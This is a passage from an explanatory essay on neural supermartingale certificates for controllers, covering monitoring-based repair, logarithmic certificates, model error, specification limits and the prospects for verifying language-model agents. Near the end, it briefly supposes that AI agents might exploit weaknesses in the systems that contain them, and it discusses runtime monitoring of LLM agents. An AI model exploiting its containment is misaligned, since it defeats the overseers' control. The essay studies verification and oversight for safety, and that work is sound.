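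The paper's running example is a random walk x that starts between 2 and 3 and moves by a random amount between −2 and 1 at each step. It stops moving if it passes 100, and it is required to be at or below 0 infinitely often. The safety function can be x − 100, which starts at −97 or lower, falls by 0.5 a step on average, and has M = 3. The probability that this function reaches 0, which happens when the walk reaches 100, is therefore at most e⁻⁴³, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. The liveness function can be x with small adjustments, because x falls by 0.5 a step on average until the walk gets to 0.

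The automaton may also have to guess. For "eventually stay in A forever", it has to guess when the system has entered A for good, and it then rejects any later departure. If it never makes this guess, the proof gives a probability of 0 even for a system that always settles in A. The safety and liveness functions must also rely on the same guesses, since otherwise each could be valid for a different behaviour of the automaton. The definition therefore requires a single choice at each step that satisfies the conditions on both functions.

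Henzinger and colleagues automated the search for certificates for systems and controllers that polynomial inequalities can describe. A solver looks for the certificate, and also for the controller if the user does not supply one. They tested the method on random walks, without neural networks. In his research statement, Žikelić lists neural controllers for such requirements as future work and says the 2025 certificates may provide the theory.

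Others were working on the same problem. In 2024, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, who had trained early neural certificates for programs, published a certificate for omega-regular requirements that hold with probability 1. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) extends such certificates to other probabilities. It came out about a month before the paper by Henzinger and colleagues, and both papers present theirs as the first certificate of this kind. The earlier paper adapts any probability-1 certificate to lower probabilities, as long as the requirement does not depend on how a run begins. Its algorithm also uses polynomials and can construct controllers. It computes both upper and lower bounds on the probability, and the gap between them shows how much either might still improve. The method is complete up to a chosen approximation error, provided that the probability-1 part of the certificate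 exists.

### Two results on finite models

Žikelić also works on Markov decision processes (MDPs) with finitely many states, where exact methods are available. One of these papers uses a *distributional* safety requirement, which limits the chance of being unsafe *at each moment* instead of the usual chance that a run is *ever* unsafe. Suppose a robot has a 0.01% chance of being in a forbidden area at every step, independently of the steps before. It meets a distributional limit of 0.01% forever, but its chance of having entered the area at least once is 63% after 10,000 steps and nearly 100% after 100,000.

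The weaker requirement suits large populations, such as robot swarms or the cars in a traffic network, where the concern is what fraction is in the wrong place at any time. Žikelić notes that even pCTL*, a standard logic for probabilistic systems, cannot express this requirement. In 2024, Žikelić, S. Akshay, Chatterjee and Tobias Meggendorfer published a method that finds a controller for distributional reach-avoid goals together with a certificate. The problem is hard because the controller may need randomization and unlimited memory. The faster of their two algorithms searches only for controllers without memory, while the other can also find some with infinite memory. A 2025 paper extends the approach to distributional omega-regular requirements.

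The other result, *Solving Long-run Average Reward Robust MDPs via Stochastic Games* (2024), is about models whose transition probabilities are uncertain. The controller has to do well under the worst probabilities within given ranges. Chatterjee, Žikelić and their co-authors show that this problem is equivalent to a game in which an opponent picks the probabilities, so existing results about such games apply. Most of Žikelić's neural certificates, by contrast, assume that the distribution of the disturbances is known exactly.

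### Repair without a model

All the proofs so far need a mathematical model of the system. Engineers often have only a simulator or the machine itself, which they can run but not describe in equations. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) address this case in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* by giving up the proof and using the certificate to generate warnings. The paper appeared at AAAI in 2025 and covers systems without randomness, so its certificates are ordinary barrier and Lyapunov functions.

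A *barrier function* B is at least 0 at the starting states and below 0 at the unsafe states. Wherever B is at least 0, the sum of B and its rate of change must also be at least 0. When B is 0.5, it can fall at a rate of at most 0.5, and when B is 0, it cannot fall at all, so a run that begins at a starting state can never reach an unsafe state.

The simplest way to repair a controller is to retrain it on recorded crashes. This finds a problem only after the crash, which may come several seconds after the bad decision. It also cannot detect a failure of stability, because no finite run shows that a system will never settle. Yu and colleagues therefore built two monitors that also check the certificate. The first flags any observed state that is unsafe or breaks a condition on B, estimating B's rate of change from successive observations. The second estimates how soon the system could reach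 an unsafe state or break a condition, given a maximum acceleration, and warns when its estimates cross user-set thresholds. The flagged states become new training data for both networks.

They tested the method on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 other drones. The state has eight variables, far more than in the group's verified systems. The original controller and barrier function were trained with SABLAS, an existing method. They used the monitors on 1,000 runs, and the table gives averages over 50 further runs.

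| Source of new training data | States flagged | Time outside unsafe states | Time with B ≥ 0 | Time with rate condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original controller) | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Crashes only | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| Crashes and certificate violations | 548 | 99.13% | 100% | 90.66% |
| Predicted violations, fewest flagged | 146 | 99.06% | 100% | 90.11% |
| Predicted violations, most flagged | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100% | 91.67% |

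Adding certificate violations cut the time spent in unsafe states from 6.01% to 0.87%, while using crashes alone cut it to 3.39%. The 146 predicted violations helped more than the 878 crash states, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

The repair improves the controller but does not prove it safe. With the repaired controller, the drone is still in an unsafe state almost 1% of the time. Its barrier function still breaks the rate condition 8 to 10% of the time, so it is not a valid certificate even on the observed runs. Yu and colleagues say that their method guarantees nothing about the repaired controller, which could in principle be worse than the original, although they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

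In a second test, a ship on a river with 32 others, the controller was already safe nearly all the time and only its barrier function needed repair. Violations of the certificate's conditions became much rarer after retraining. In both tests the retraining took place after the monitored runs. Yu and colleagues see the predictive monitor as suitable for use during operation as well, and on one plotted drone run it anticipated a break of the barrier condition before the drone reached the unsafe region. They leave its use on deployed controllers, and the extension to random systems, to future work. Žikelić lists a further paper on monitoring and shielding for 2026. (A shield switches to a safe backup controller when danger is near, whereas the repair method needs no backup.)

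### Successors to the 2023 method

The clearest improvement on RASMs has come from another group. Badings and colleagues train a network to represent the logarithm of a RASM instead of the RASM itself. At p = 0.999999, a RASM has to climb from 1 to a million, but its logarithm only from 0 to about 13.8. The network can therefore be much less steep, and the verifier can use a coarser grid. In one worked example with p = 0.9999, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser along each axis. The logarithmic certificate must satisfy

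log E[exp(V(next state))] ≤ V(current state) − ε,

which is the multiplicative condition from CLAPS with γ = e^(−ε), written in logarithms.

Their second improvement is a tighter bound on the Lipschitz constants of the two networks. It weights each neuron by how strongly that neuron can affect the output, and takes 0.2 seconds to compute. They compared both changes with their own implementation of the 2023 method on its three tasks and a harder version of the linear task. The table gives the highest probability, out of seven levels from 80% to 99.9999%, that each version certified within 30 minutes in at least eight of ten attempts.

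| Task | 2023 method | Tighter Lipschitz bounds only | Logarithm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | none | 99% | 99.9999% |
| Inverted pendulum | 80% | 90% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| Collision avoidance | 80% | 99% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |

The logarithm accounts for most of the gain. Some of the gap may come from the time limit, since the original paper allowed three hours and certified over 90% on the last two tasks. Even so, the new method needed less than three minutes on average to certify 99.9999% on every task in the table.

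Systems with more dimensions remain difficult to certify. With three state variables, Badings and colleagues certified a probability of 99.9999% on one task and 99.99% on another. In a preliminary test with four, they certified 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten attempts. They found the method fairly robust to the choice of starting controller, though no single combination of settings worked well on every task.

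The 2023 method is also limited because it treats time as a series of separate steps. A real pendulum moves between its controller's actions, and a proof about the steps does not cover that motion. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, replace the expected change over one step with the expected rate of change at each instant. Their certificate is at most α at initial states and at least β at unsafe states, and it proves a reach-avoid probability of at least 1 − α/β, the same form of bound as a RASM gives. They check the conditions with interval bounds and subdivide any region where the bounds are too loose.

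The certificate also has conditions for keeping the system in the target with a stated probability. The theory behind these conditions assumes that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium point, but the noise in Neustroev and colleagues' pendulum experiment is constant, so it is unclear whether the guarantee applies there. Both of their test systems have two state variables, and both controllers were fixed in advance. They suggest training the controller along with the certificate and adopting the adaptive grids that Žikelić's group and Badings's group use.

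## What the certificates offer AI safety, and where they stop

In December 2025 Žikelić set out his aims in a research statement and in a talk at QuantFormal, a workshop at the Indian computer science conference FSTTCS. In the talk, Žikelić lists five requirements for a method that produces neural controllers:

1. It runs without human help.
2. It handles general continuous systems, whereas older automatic methods from control theory need polynomial equations.
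3. It gives hard guarantees. Sampling and testing give only soft ones.
4. It covers long or even infinite runs.
5. It allows for randomness in the environment, because a proof needs a model of the system and the model may be imprecise or noisy.

Žikelić's last slide repeats the list and describes the goal as "Safe autonomy (towards guaranteed safe AI)". In the statement, he writes of "guaranteed safe AI-enabled autonomy" and worries about settings such as critical infrastructure, aircraft, autonomous vehicles and healthcare devices. He does not discuss the catastrophic risks or governance of advanced AI in either place.

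Two of his plans would take the certificates beyond a single machine with a known model. One concerns environments with other decision-makers, such as drivers, whose choices follow no known distribution. He wants to explore whether supermartingales can give guarantees there. In the simplest version, the certificate would have to fall on average whatever the others do:

max over b of E[V(next state)] ≤ V(current state) − ε,

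where b ranges over the other agents' possible actions. Such a proof would hold even against hostile drivers. For that reason it may not exist in ordinary traffic, where another car can always ram yours.

The other plan is reinforcement learning without a known model, in which the algorithm would learn a certificate from data along with the controller. This is hard to reconcile with his third requirement, because without a model the algorithm can only use samples to estimate the average of V after a step. If a disturbance with a probability of one in a million causes the crash, 10,000 samples will miss it 99% of the time. Žikelić presents the plan as a way to improve existing safe-learning algorithms and does not promise proofs.

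### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

The phrase on the last slide matches the title of a 2024 paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Žikelić does not cite it in the talk or the statement, so the match may be a coincidence, but his method closely fits their scheme. They propose that an AI system should come with a proof of safety, built from three parts.

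| Part | What it is | In Žikelić's method |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world | The dynamics and the distribution of the disturbances, which the user supplies |
| Safety specification | A mathematical description of which effects are acceptable | The target, the unsafe set and the probability p, which the user supplies |
| Verifier | A procedure that provides a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model | The learner-verifier loop, which finds and checks a RASM |

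A RASM therefore supplies the proof, and the user must supply the other two parts. The proof is still a real contribution because it covers a neural network acting in a random environment over an unlimited time. But Dalrymple and colleagues have far more powerful systems in mind, and for those, the parts left to the user may be the hardest to get right.

Dalrymple was also the founding director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). One group of its researchers has the task of designing languages for world models, probabilistic specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, these certificates are meant to show that a controller combined with a world model meets its specification, which is what a RASM does. The active projects include Mirco Giacobbe's "Supermartingale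 Certificates for Temporal Logic" and Alessandro Abate's project on certifying AI agents. Both men also worked on the omega-regular certificates that preceded those of Žikelić's group.

ARIA originally hoped the programme would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers", and it set aside £18 million for fine-tuning machine learning models. Frontier AI then advanced faster than expected, and ARIA moved the money to tools for modelling and verification. The programme now aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical systems, both software and physical machines, and its current call for proposals is about cybersecurity.

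### If the model is wrong

A proof about a model applies to a real machine only as far as the model matches the machine. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an essay by a supporter of formal methods, warns that proofs give assurance "between the implementation and the spec" but not between the spec and the world.

The random walk from 10 to 0, with an unsafe state at 20, shows how much the probability of success can depend on the disturbances. The RASM V(x) = 1.4^(x−10) certified a success probability of 96.5%, assuming the walk steps up 40% of the time. The table gives the true probability of success if that assumption is wrong.

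| Actual chance of a step up | Actual probability of success | Is the 96.5% guarantee true? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 98.3% | Yes |
| 42% | 96.2% | No |
| 45% | 88.1% | No |
| 50% | 50.0% | No |

An error of two percentage points makes the guarantee false, as the walk then fails slightly more often than the certificate allows. With an error of five points, it fails more than three times as often as allowed.

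The best reply is to put the uncertainty into the model. Suppose the engineers know only that the chance of a step up is at most 42%. The function 1.35^(x−10) falls on average for every chance up to that limit and certifies 95.0% for all of them. Covering the whole range lowers the certified probability by 1.5 percentage points. Žikelić and his co-authors have used the same worst-case reasoning for finite models. ARIA wants its modelling languages to represent several kinds of uncertainty, and it wants the models to err on the side of caution.

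Someone still has to justify the 42%, and the data behind it may come from calm days. A range for one number also does not protect against other kinds of error. For example, Žikelić's models draw each disturbance independently of the last, but a gust of wind lasts for many steps. Engineers can add the wind's strength to the state, but this gives the verifier another dimension to cover.

### Writing down what is unsafe

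The user must also describe the unsafe states as a region of the state space. That is easy for the group's test systems, where the region is a range of angles or a couple of obstacles, but harder for a household robot. If the robot's state consists of its position and speed, the user cannot define an unsafe set that protects a vase someone has just put on the floor, because the model has no variable for the vase. A RASM could correctly certify that the robot reaches the kitchen with probability 99% even if the robot breaks a vase on every trip.

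Mike Dodds of the formal-methods company Galois made this objection the title of a 2025 essay, *Specifications Don't Exist*. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly argues that training language models on human preferences or written principles moves the alignment problem into those preferences and principles. Automatically translating plain language into formal specifications does not yet solve the problem either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, found that such translations usually follow the rules of the formal language but often get the meaning wrong, so a proof built on one can give false assurance.

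Every attempt to make a machine safe relies on some idea of what is unsafe, and a RASM at least makes that idea explicit. In reinforcement learning, it is implicit in the reward, where a crash may count the same as losing ten deliveries. An inspector can read an unsafe set and notice that it omits a hazard, such as breaking a vase. I expect an explicit unsafe set to work well for aircraft, whose hazards engineers have catalogued for decades, and badly for a general assistant, whose possible harms nobody can list. Omega-regular specifications do not change this much, because the user can say when and how often things must happen but still has to define each region.

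### From small controllers to language models

The tasks with proofs have two or three state variables, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. A robot arm with seven joints has 14, an angle and a speed for each joint. Žikelić's answer is to divide the problem. CLAPS divides the task into steps, and in the talk he names dividing the state space as a future direction, which could let each certificate cover only some of the variables. Engineers can also limit the proof to the most important part of the system. Emergency braking, for instance, depends largely on the distance to the car ahead and the speeds of the two cars. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly argues that formal verification of software cannot remove every risk but can secure a substantial share of the vulnerable components.

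Certifying language models is a more distant goal, partly because of their size. A controller with two hidden layers of 128 units has about 17,000 parameters, while large language models have many billions. A more fundamental obstacle is that the RASM verifier requires a bounded space of numerical states, equations for the next state and a known distribution of disturbances. When a language model answers a question, the next state depends on what a person does with the answer, which no one has equations to describe.

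*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* points out that general verification problems quickly become computationally hard, which limits the prospects for certifying alignment in open-ended use. These worst-case results do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. For example, verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard in general, yet Žikelić's method settled most of the digit-recognition cases.

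Supporters of formal verification reply that people should choose designs whose safety can be formally proved, as one of them argues in a comment on the critical essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. For example, a language model might suggest a route for a drone while a small verified controller flies it. If the controller could refuse the route, the proof would cover the drone's movements however bad the suggestion was, but it would not cover harm caused by the language model's words.

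Monitoring is another possible link. In the talk, Žikelić lists "Runtime monitoring and safeguarding of LLM agents" as a possible topic for students, which shows an interest but not yet a research programme. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes such monitoring as the most mature part of its field and the only approach with demonstrated use in production. However, the guarantees from monitoring cover only one or a few steps. Supermartingales are designed to turn one-step checks into statements about whole runs, so they would fill this gap if someone could supply a suitable model of the agent's surroundings.

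The review also describes an experiment with agents that use software tools to carry out transactions. Blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to complete their tasks safely. In Žikelić's terms, a RASM has to prove both halves of a reach-avoid goal, while a monitor that blocks actions works on the "avoid" half and may leave the agent unable to reach the target.

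Many safety researchers would prioritize monitoring over proofs. In *Expert Survey* (2025), 53 experts rated 105 research areas for importance and tractability. They rated practical evaluation and monitoring above theoretical work, and oversight of language-model agents scored 19.7 out of 25. The US standards agency NIST (2026) has also presented a mathematical proof, based on Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness, as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

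### When AI writes the proofs

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, has long argued that the cost of formal verification is about to fall sharply. He expects AI to build systems with verified proofs of safety "rapidly and cheaply". Recent work on ordinary software supports his view. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). They show that 239 entry points, where other programs call on a library, cannot crash. *ProofStudio* (2026) notes that this holds under stated assumptions about how the code runs and limits on the size of its inputs.

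That is about 750,000 lines per entry point, far more than anyone will read, but nobody has to read them because a program called a proof assistant checks every step. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes the principle from an ARIA funding call: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Žikelić's loop has worked this way since 2021. The learner doesn't have to be reliable, because its output is accepted only if the verifier approves it.

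If proofs become easier to produce, his method could benefit in at least two ways. AI agents could look for certificates in the form of explicit formulas, like the one for the random walk, which might avoid the need for a grid in systems with many variables. They could also prove that the verifier's own code is correct. Users currently have to trust that code, and a bug could cause it to accept a false certificate.

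Even a machine-checked proof does not show that the world model and the specification are right. These are easier to get right for software, because a processor's behaviour has an exact published description and "does not crash" is a short requirement. A drone in the wind has neither advantage. Even with a flawless, machine-checked proof of the 96.5% guarantee from an AI, the random walk would fail 12% of the time if the real chance of a step up were 45%. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), an account of one engineer's work with a fleet of AI agents, observes that AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, changed "the cost of trusting them". *ProofStudio* likewise concludes that scientists and engineers still need to read formal statements and inspect their assumptions.

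This helps explain why much of the new effort goes into the software around AI systems. Shafto, Ono and Kominers (2026), in *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?*, call for mathematical verification to become a national mission. *AI Security Priorities* ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, partly because AI agents might exploit weaknesses in the systems that contain them. With ARIA funding, researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland have started Keystone, a project to build verified software for running language models. They want to prove that a fast, heavily optimised program computes the same function as a simple mathematical description of the model. Such a proof would rule out errors in the optimisation, but it could hold even if the model gives dangerous answers.
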